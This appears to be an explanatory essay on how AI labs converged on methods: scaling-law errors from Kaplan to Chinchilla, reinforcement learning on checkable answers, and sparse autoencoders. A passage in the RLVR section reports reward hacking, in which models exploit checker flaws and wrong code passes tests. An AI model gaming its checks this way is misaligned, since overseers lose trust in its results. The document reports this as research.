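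### Where the exponent went wrong

DeepMind suspected that the discrepancy came from the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. Developers usually lower it during a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had not matched that decline to the length of each run. Two teams tested this explanation in June 2024, more than four years after the original paper, and both found that it accounted for very little of the discrepancy.

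Porian and colleagues rebuilt the 2020 study with 16 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, over 900 training runs and two collections of web text. They then corrected one thing at a time and recalculated the exponent for parameters:

| Set-up, with each change added in turn | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| As in the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
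| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the settings for each model size, with no decline | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues originally measured 0.88, then adjusted it.

The first correction was to count all of a model's parameters. A language model begins with a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and ends with a layer that turns numbers back into a prediction. The size of both depends mainly on the vocabulary and the width of the network, so they make up much of a small model and almost none of a large one. Kaplan and colleagues left both out of their parameter counts because the curves looked cleaner without them. By a formula that Pearce and Song fitted to DeepMind's models, a network with 1 million parameters on Kaplan's count has about 5.7 million in total,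 and one with 1 billion has 1.05 billion. A thousandfold increase on Kaplan's count is therefore only about a 180-fold increase in total parameters. Leaving parameters out made the best model size seem to rise faster with compute than it does.

The warmup is the start of a training run, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. For some of the small models, that was longer than the best full run would have been. Those models needed extra text to get past the warmup, which raised the amount of text that appeared best for small compute budgets. As a result, that amount appeared to grow very little as budgets increased.

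The last correction mostly concerns batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. The 2020 study used about half a million tokens for every model, which left the best small runs with only a few hundred updates. Kaplan and colleagues corrected for this by calculation, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. Porian and colleagues instead tuned the batch size and learning rate for each model size. Their final exponent matched DeepMind's even though they kept the learning rate constant after the warmup, so the learning rate decline that DeepMind suspected was responsible is not needed to get that result.

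Pearce and Song needed almost no compute for their explanation. They rewrote DeepMind's formula using Kaplan's way of counting parameters and simulated models in Kaplan's size range, which gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five models of at most 5 million parameters each and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they counted as Kaplan had.

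The two teams disagree about how much the counting mattered. Pearce and Song call it the primary cause, while in Porian and colleagues' experiments it explains less than half of the fall from about 0.85 to 0.50. They differ partly because Pearce and Song were trying to explain the adjusted 0.73 and did not identify the warmup problem. Porian and colleagues also used about a thousand times as much compute. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also support the counting explanation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). Subtracting a constant from every parameter count in DeepMind's data made the best number of tokens per parameter fall as compute rose, as it does under Kaplan's rule.

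Any large laboratory had enough compute to find these mistakes. Each of Porian and colleagues' scaling experiments took less than a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. But Porian and colleagues knew that something was wrong, whereas a laboratory in 2020 would have been checking a result that appeared to work. Some of the usual checks would even have been reassuring. The long warmup and large batches made small models look worse than they should, while leaving the last layer out of the compute count made them appear to use less compute than they did. In Porian and colleagues' data these effects nearly cancelled, so the curve of loss against compute looked almost the same before and after all the corrections, although the recommended model sizes were very different.

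Some researchers kept using Kaplan's way of counting parameters after the field dropped the rule. Pearce and Song list several studies from 2023 and 2024 that still leave out the same parameters, including one by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

### What the mistake cost

Gundlach and colleagues estimated that switching from Kaplan's split to DeepMind's would cut the compute needed to reach the same error by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. Most of the individual design changes they tested, such as better optimisers, cut compute by less than a factor of two.

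The penalty grows steeply with scale. According to their formula, Kaplan's split uses only about 1% more compute than necessary at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but 1.8 times the necessary compute at 10²¹ and about 7 times at 10²³. A developer who tried both splits on small models would therefore have had little reason to prefer either.

Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 3.7 assumes that DeepMind's law is true and that developers followed Kaplan's rule and then DeepMind's, so it does not measure how much compute the industry actually wasted. They warn that "it is unclear for many models what scaling recipe they were using". For example, given Gopher's actual parameters and tokens, their equations imply that DeepMind used about 4 times the compute it needed, compared with about 13 times if it had followed Kaplan's rule. DeepMind may have copied GPT-3 instead.

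The numbers also depend on the constants in DeepMind's law. With a corrected set from Epoch AI, which Pearce and Song give, the 3.7 falls to about 2.4 and Gopher's excess to about 2. Neither calculation includes the compute needed to run a model after training, which rises with the model's size. Gopher gives worse answers than Chinchilla and, with four times as many parameters, needs roughly four times the compute for every token it processes or generates.

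## The rule of 20 tokens per parameter

In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. DeepMind used this rule to design Chinchilla, which took the same compute to train as Gopher and had a quarter as many parameters, but did better on almost every test DeepMind gave it. Many developers adopted the rule. One of the three calculations behind it contained an error that went uncorrected for two years, but the rule turned out to be about right.

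### Three estimates of the best split

The team trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most of the models in the analysis had more than 500 million parameters, while many of those in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million. The team estimated the best split in three ways.

One method used training curves. The team trained each size of model four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. For each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they found which model had the lowest error. The best number of parameters and the best number of tokens both grew as compute to the power 0.50.

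In another method, the team picked nine amounts of compute and trained models of many sizes at each, giving smaller models more text so that every run in a group used the same amount. Within each group, error fell and then rose as model size increased. The team fitted a parabola to these errors and took its lowest point as the best model size for that amount of compute. This gave exponents of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens.

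The last method fitted one formula to the final errors of all these runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error, N is its number of parameters and D is its number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the error added by having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the error added by training on a limited amount of text.

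The best split follows from the formula. A laboratory with compute C can afford D = C/(6N) tokens, so a model 1% larger gets about 1% less text. The size penalty then shrinks by about α% and the text penalty grows by about β%. At the best split these two changes cancel out, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving for N and D gives:

- N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))
- D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))
- G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

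If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every scale. If α is larger than β, the ratio rises with compute. DeepMind's fit gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so the exponents were 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

The small difference between those exponents and the others adds up over a long extrapolation. For Gopher's compute, the training curves gave a best size of 67 billion parameters and the formula gave 40 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues reported this gap and explained that the best model size seemed to grow more slowly at high compute, and that their fitting procedure gave most weight to the larger runs. This explanation was plausible and gave readers little reason to suspect a mistake.

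### Testing the rule on a large model

DeepMind gave Chinchilla 70 billion parameters, the top of the range from 40 to 70 billion, partly because of how much training text it had. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Professional forecasters had expected the best model of June 2023 to reach 63.4%. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection.

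This was strong evidence that Gopher had been too large for its training text. It was weaker evidence for the number 20, because DeepMind didn't train a model with 40 billion or 100 billion parameters using the same compute. DeepMind had also changed the optimiser and slightly changed the tokeniser and the mix of text, so the new split of compute between parameters and tokens may not explain the whole improvement. The team acknowledged having only two comparable runs at large scale.

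They also compared the two rules at small scale. Of two models trained with 10²¹ FLOP each, the one with 2.8 billion parameters, about the size their rule recommended, beat the one with 4.7 billion, about the size the 2020 rule recommended. They repeated the fixed-budget experiment on a different collection of web text and on computer code, and got parameter exponents of 0.50 and 0.53 respectively.

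### The error in the formula

Two years later, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the formula. They did not have DeepMind's data, but a chart in DeepMind's paper contained most of what they needed. The paper's file stored the chart as a list of shapes, so they could read off the exact position and colour of each point. The position gave a model's size and compute, and the colour gave its error to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and set aside five outliers, whose models were trained on very little text for their size.

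They fitted the same formula to the other 240 runs and got clearly different constants. The table shows what the equations above give for each set of constants at Chinchilla's compute of 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Constants | A | B | α | β | Best parameters | Best tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, as printed | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
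| DeepMind's, before rounding | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Corrected | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

The middle row agrees with the 40 billion parameters that DeepMind had projected. The corrected constants give a result close to the model DeepMind built, which had 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. They also explain Gopher's poor results. By the corrected formula, Gopher's shortage of training text added 0.132 to its error, while its limited size added only 0.050. For Chinchilla, the two penalties are nearly equal, at 0.075 and 0.081.

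DeepMind's confidence intervals also suggested a problem. The paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the parameter exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues got a range about 50 times as wide from 240 runs. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a range as narrow as DeepMind's would have required about 2,500 times as many, or 600,000. DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. A careful reader could also have noticed that the paper's best estimate, 0.46, lay outside that interval.

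Borgeaud, one of the paper's lead authors, confirmed the cause. The fitting program searches for the constants that minimize the total mismatch between the formula and the data, and stops when further steps barely reduce it. DeepMind had averaged the mismatch over all the runs instead of adding it up. This made every improvement look tiny, so the program stopped too soon. The team estimated the uncertainty by refitting the formula to random samples of the data. Those fits also stopped almost where they had started, which made them look very consistent.

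Rounding added further error for anyone who used the printed constants. Shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the predicted text penalty by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The unrounded values appeared only in comments in the paper's source files.

Eleven days after the replication came out, Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a blog post, reported that model sizes extracted directly from the original file differed from the replication's by about 10%. Its author blamed the replicators' code, which estimated the height of the axis labels to locate them. But the post's calculation assumed that a dashed line marked 40 billion parameters. After an exchange with the replicators, the author concluded that the line was at 39.554 billion, and that this was enough to produce the 10% difference. With the line there, the replicators' positions for the other labels are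 almost exactly right, so most of the error seems to have been in the post's calculation. The difference hardly affects the conclusion, since the post's refitted constants are within about one standard error of the replicators'.

### Why the rule survived

The faulty fit did little harm to the rule, which didn't depend on it. The training curves and the fixed budgets both pointed to about 20 tokens per parameter, and DeepMind had used them to choose Chinchilla's size and then tested that choice directly. If DeepMind had published only the formula, developers might well have copied a ratio three times too high.

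Even that mistake would have been fairly small. By the corrected formula, a 41-billion-parameter model trained with Chinchilla's compute would have wasted about 11% of it, because loss changes little with model size near the optimum. The model would also have been cheaper to run.

The error did more damage in research that used the formula for other purposes. Besiroglu and colleagues list studies of carbon emissions and of running costs, a widely read essay on whether the world would run out of training text, and several pieces of Epoch AI's own work, all of which had used DeepMind's constants without checking them. Few scaling studies are easy to check. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers and found that 19 came with analysis code and 17 with model checkpoints or scores.

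Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues later found a problem with the model sizes too. DeepMind's paper gives the parameter count and internal dimensions of each of 50 models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the counts from the dimensions with a standard formula and got a different number for every model, by 7.4% on average and up to 15.2%. A modified formula matched 44 of the 50, but they could not tell which count DeepMind had used in its analysis.

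The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter with any of the three parameter counts. The researchers then deliberately distorted the model sizes to see what would break the rule. Multiplying every size by the same factor changes the ratio but keeps it constant across compute budgets. Exaggerating the differences between small and large models makes the best ratio fall as compute rises, as does subtracting a constant from every size. These results are good evidence that the rule is robust to errors in the model sizes, but they are not a new test of it, because the training runs are still DeepMind's.

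### Training beyond the compute-optimal point

The rule minimises error for a given amount of training compute and does not count the compute used to run the model afterwards. A model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token in training and 2N per token in use. Once users have put three times as many tokens through a model as it was trained on, running it has taken as much compute as training it.

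Training a smaller model on more text therefore saves compute overall if the model will be heavily used. By the corrected formula, a model half the best size for Chinchilla's training budget needs 2.5 times as much text and 26% more training compute to reach the same error. It then uses half as much compute per token when run, which offsets the extra training compute after about 2 trillion tokens.

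Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked this out for many combinations of quality and demand. They calculated that a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model, and expects users to run 10 trillion tokens through it, should instead train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text, saving 28% of the total compute. However, they used DeepMind's faulty constants. With the corrected ones, the same substitution saves about 41%, because the 30-billion-parameter model needs much less training text, so running it makes up more of the total.

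They also trained 47 models to see whether small networks eventually stop learning. The models kept learning throughout the tested range, which went up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 1,000 for the others. But their progress became slower than a formula fitted only at ordinary ratios would predict.

Developers had already moved in this direction. Sardana and colleagues report that Meta trained the Llama 3 family on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter model. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives the figures for OLMo-7B and Llama 3 70B. The figure for the largest Llama 3 model can be calculated from its training compute.

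| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| OLMo-7B (2024) | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 350 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 |
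| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |

By the corrected formula, Meta spent about 5.5 times as much compute on the 8-billion model as it needed to reach that error, and got a model about a quarter of the compute-optimal size. This estimate is rough because it applies constants fitted to DeepMind's training text to Meta's, at token-to-parameter ratios far beyond those DeepMind tested. The largest model in the family was much closer to the rule. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) say in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that developers still often train their largest models near the compute-optimal point and deliberately overtrain the smaller ones.

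A newer way of using models, in which a developer has a model attempt a problem many times and keeps a correct answer, strengthens the case for small models because they can make more attempts for the same money. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added the number of attempts to the scaling law and fitted it to 106 models. With a fixed budget for attempts, the best models were much smaller than the rule recommends and trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. But all their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. Their measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, while in practice a developer needs a way to pick out the right answer.

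### What the best ratio depends on

Even when the only goal is to minimize training compute, recent work treats the ratio of 20 as specific to particular data and methods. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) supports growing parameters and tokens at the same rate, using both theory and DeepMind's data, but the ratio between them depends on coefficients that researchers have to measure. DeepSeek found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality text.

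The best number of tokens per parameter also depends on how long the tokens are. A token can stand for a few letters or a whole word, depending on how a developer splits up text. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) varied token length and found that the best amount of text grows in proportion to parameters when measured in bytes, not in tokens. A developer whose tokens are twice as long as DeepMind's should therefore expect a different ratio.

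The formula may also be too simple. It treats the size penalty and the text penalty as independent, so extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found that increasing model size and the amount of text together lowers error by more than the formula predicts. It raised the sum of the two penalties to an adjustable power, which cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Under the new formula, the best number of tokens per parameter fell as compute rose on one set of models and increased on another. For the first set, the ratios recommended by the old and new formulas differed about tenfold at ten times the compute used in the data. On DeepMind's original measurements, though, the new formula did no better.

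The best ratio was already very uncertain under the old formula. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that their corrected fit was consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more.

### How independently developers checked the rule

The spread of this rule looks more like informed convergence than herding. The evidence was public, and several laboratories ran their own experiments. By the time the error in the formula came to light, Google's work on PaLM 2 had confirmed that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, and DeepSeek had found roughly the same. Meta ran new fixed-budget experiments for Llama 3. Unlike people in a cascade, developers also departed from the rule when they had a good reason to.

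The checks were less independent than they look, because the laboratories copied DeepMind's method as well as its conclusion. Czech and colleagues list Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among those that have used the fixed-budget method, and they found a bias in it. The curve of error against model size is usually lopsided, so the lowest point of a fitted parabola misses the true minimum, and it can miss by more when the tested sizes aren't centred on that minimum. Applying the method to Meta's published data, they found that it overestimated the best number of tokens for the largest Llama 3 model by about 60%. That would waste 6.5% of the training compute, worth about $1.4 million.

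A developer who trains every model at 20 tokens per parameter can predict quite well how a larger model at that ratio will do, but also gets almost no evidence on whether another ratio would be better. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, examined scaling laws fitted to models that all have the same ratio. Parameters and tokens then rise in step, so the two penalties shrink together and researchers can barely tell from the data which of them is responsible for the remaining error. DeepMind's runs covered ratios from 0.04 to 341 and passed the paper's test for sufficient variety. Of the 24 published studies the paper could assess, 13 failed, mostly by a modest margin.

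## The 2025 rush into reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Scaling laws deal with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. From late 2024 the leading laboratories also converged on a method for the next stage of training, reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR). It rewards a model for outputs that a program can verify, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem. Frontier laboratories could measure the gains for themselves, and later progress supported their choice. Academic and open-source researchers also rushed to work on RLVR, but many of them tested their ideas on one family of models, Qwen2.5-Math, and a few benchmarks. Some of their findings did not hold for other models.

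### A result first, and a recipe four months later

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI credited a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" and showed accuracy rising smoothly with training compute, but did not describe the algorithm or the training data. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage. Rivals therefore knew what kind of method had worked, and how well, but had to work out the details themselves.

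Alibaba released a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in November 2024, and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and described its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Anthropic announced its first reasoning model on 24 February, in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025). Five developers had released such models in under six months.

Alibaba and Google moved before DeepSeek published its recipe, and Anthropic had only about a month to use it. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) noted in February that the leading American companies might already have made similar breakthroughs and kept them private. A commenter on a forum copy of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, asked whether the simplest version of DeepSeek's recipe had already been obvious to the big laboratories. Outsiders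 can date the releases but not the decisions behind them, because the laboratories keep their experiments secret.

### How the training loop works

The simplest version was R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without any human examples of reasoning. It started from an ordinary pre-trained model and repeated these steps 10,400 times:

1. Take 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic whose answers a program can check.
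2. Have the model write 16 answers to each, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Have the program mark every answer, by comparing it with a key or by running the model's code on test cases. A second reward goes to answers that keep the reasoning and the final answer in separate marked parts.
4. Compare each answer with the others to the same question, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage".
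5. Adjust the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely. A limit called clipping keeps any single adjustment small, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and counting only the reward for being right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

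R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% as it trained on about 5.3 million of its own answers. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although DeepSeek had not rewarded either habit directly. But R1-Zero mixed languages and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, so DeepSeek used example conversations and further rounds of training to make R1.

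### Why this was mostly informed convergence at the frontier

A laboratory could test DeepSeek's recipe itself by writing new problems, running the loop on a model it already had, and checking whether the score went up. This comparison is also cleaner than the one between Chinchilla and Gopher, because the models before and after the run differ only in that training. A trial on a small model takes little compute compared with a flagship run. Later adopters could therefore add their own evidence, unlike followers in a cascade.

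The laboratories also shared a reason to reward models for passing tests, whatever their rivals were doing. They all wanted coding customers, and code is easy to check by running it.

By late 2026, models trained with reinforcement learning had solved previously unsolved research problems, which they couldn't have done by memorising answers. Those models also had better pre-training and far more compute, so their success doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed or whether some neglected method would have done better.

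Convergence also left the laboratories with a shared weakness, since the training loop reinforces whatever the checker accepts. DeepSeek had avoided using neural networks to mark reasoning problems because models learn to exploit the networks' mistakes, a behaviour called reward hacking. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of checkers' errors and found plenty of cases where simple programs were fooled too, although many researchers had assumed this was hard. In one study, an automated attacker found code that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks it tried from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. In another, researchers planted a flaw that made a checker accept wrong answers containing the word "python". The model trained with that checker got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% when the checker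 was sound.

Random marking errors mostly slowed learning, but errors that a model could learn to trigger were dangerous. If every laboratory rewards models for passing tests, their models may learn to cheat in similar ways. A safety team would then gain little reassurance from seeing the same behaviour in a rival's model.

### Rewarding a coin toss

Few academics can afford to train a large model, so they needed a small one that was good at mathematics and free to download. Most chose Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, June 2025) tested how much the 7-billion-parameter version depended on correct rewards. It kept the usual training loop but replaced the rewards with progressively worse ones, then measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

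| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct ones. On Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers generally achieved little or made the models worse. Shao and colleagues then tried two training methods recently proposed by other researchers. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on the others. The team cited ten recent papers whose conclusions were based on experiments centred on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

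Part of the gain may reflect an understated starting score. In *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, Graphcore Research notes that critics put the untrained model's true score at 64.3%, not 49.4%. From that starting point, the final scores imply gains of 14.2 points with correct rewards and 6.5 with coin tosses, so random rewards would produce less than half the improvement that correct ones do. In an essay covering seven papers on reinforcement learning, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that understated starting scores were a common problem.

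Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had been trained on problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also correctly answered 53.6% of these unfinished problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On a newer benchmark from May 2025, neither model could complete any problems. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training text included MATH-500 problems.

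Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's accuracy, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Shao and colleagues' own data show a similar pattern on the 2025 AIME, which came out after Qwen's training. Correct rewards did clearly better than all the substitute rewards, whose effects ranged from −0.4 to +4.5 points.

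### The dispute over why random rewards help

Rewards assigned by coin toss should teach a model nothing, because over many answers they push equally in both directions. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to the clipping in step 5. Clipping limits the rise in a token's probability to a fixed proportion of its current value. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards could therefore strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math reasoned by writing Python code, which it couldn't run, in 65% of its answers. After training, it did so in over 90%. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest.

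Chen, Li and colleagues rejected this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025). They calculated an upper bound on the effect of clipping and concluded that the effect was too small to teach the model anything useful. They also reported gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, so leaked problems in Qwen2.5-Math couldn't be the whole cause either. They suggested that random rewards do less harm to stronger models, which give fewer wrong answers for the rewards to reinforce. However, their tests relied mainly on MATH-500.

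*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) added evidence for leaked answers from inside the model. The researchers copied internal activity from a Qwen model trained on bad rewards into the original model and traced the retrieval of memorised answers to a few middle layers. Amplifying or damping particular neurons in those layers strengthened or suppressed the effect. Llama had no such mechanism. The newer Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of memorisation as Qwen2.5-Math, so switching to a later Qwen model would not have solved the problem.

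In an autumn 2026 experiment, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of main pre-training and one after a little further training on selected text. Both were trained on the same answers to newly generated problems, with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 percentage points on average over 16 runs, and the earlier one gained 2.9. Leaked answers can't explain this difference, because the problems were new. Chen and colleagues' explanation doesn't account for it either, because both versions learned from the same right and wrong answers.

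In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with meaningless tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best run's score still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The instruction may have been enough to bring out a skill that the model already had but seldom used. Results varied greatly between runs, and the typical benefit was smaller than the best runs suggest.

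Gupta and Joshi concluded in October 2026 that the question was still open, because the competing studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are partly compatible. Memorised answers probably account for much of Qwen2.5-Math's gain on MATH-500, while the gains on new problems need another explanation.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

If random rewards can raise scores, correct rewards may also do little more than bring out what a model already knows. Yue, Chen and colleagues had raised this possibility in April 2025 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right.

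In a hypothetical example, a model solves each of ten problems on 10% of its attempts before training. After training, it always solves seven and never solves the other three. Its score with one attempt per problem rises from 10% to 70%. With 128 attempts per problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve all ten, while the trained one would still solve seven.

The real results looked like a milder version of this. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the pattern in Qwen and Llama models and in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. The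 original model had produced at least one valid solution to most of those problems, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. In contrast, training a model on a stronger model's answers did extend the range of problems it could solve.

They limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that longer training and better exploration might change it. Some later evidence counts against that conclusion. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with new arithmetic problems, correct rewards took Qwen beyond their estimate of the original model's ceiling. But Wu and colleagues estimated ceilings from 16 attempts, which is often too few for an original model to overtake a trained one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can go beyond the original model if the problems come in a planned sequence.

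The starting model matters a great deal. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo versions that both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one and 55% for the other. The debate also matters less in practice than it first appears to. A model that finds a proof on its first attempt is far more useful than one that finds it once in a thousand, especially when checking a thousand attempts is impractical. What frontier models achieved in 2026 makes a low fixed ceiling hard to believe in, but it can't settle the argument, because the laboratories improved the underlying models at the same time.

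Some apparent gains came from changes in how models formatted their answers, rather than from new abilities or better use of old ones. Researchers often test whether mathematical training helps with other subjects, using a program to find the model's answer in its text. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, describes a model that wrote the correct option in a sentence before training and in a box afterwards. A program that searched only the box counted this as an improvement. On multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, the average gain for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models was 22.5 points when measured with programs copied from public code. When Lyu read all the answers in the same way, the gain was 4.0 points. On a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, almost none of the reported gain came from the format.

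### Why researchers kept using Qwen

The warning about Qwen was public by June 2025, with data that other teams could easily check. That would be enough to break an information cascade. But of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Some of those 44 also used other models, and the survey covers only research on checkers' errors, so the figure doesn't describe the whole field. It does suggest that the habit of using Qwen continued after the warning.

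Researchers had practical reasons to keep using Qwen models even after the warning. The models are free, strong for their size and easy to improve. New methods are also easier to compare with older ones if everybody starts from the same model, and this advantage grows with the number of users. Individual researchers also benefit from a model that improves easily, since a method that raises scores is easier to publish.

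The drawback is that a large number of papers may together contain few independent tests. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with about 76% with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. Someone who tested only Qwen would have missed this and concluded that the method tolerates badly flawed checkers.

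## Sparse autoencoders and the interpretability teams

Interpretability researchers have no answer key to check their results against, because nobody knows in advance which concepts a language model uses or how it stores them. In 2024 the interpretability teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all invested in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a tool for finding those concepts. In March 2025 DeepMind's team reported that a much simpler tool had done better than SAEs at spotting harmful requests, and made SAE research a lower priority. The simpler tool was well known and took little compute, so researchers could have made the comparison sooner.

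### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The individual numbers are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible reason for such polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping unrelated concepts. Each concept would then be a pattern across many neurons, with only a few patterns active at a time.

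An SAE is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features. It converts the activations x into a longer list of feature strengths z, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds x from them:

- z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
- x̂ = W₂z + b₂

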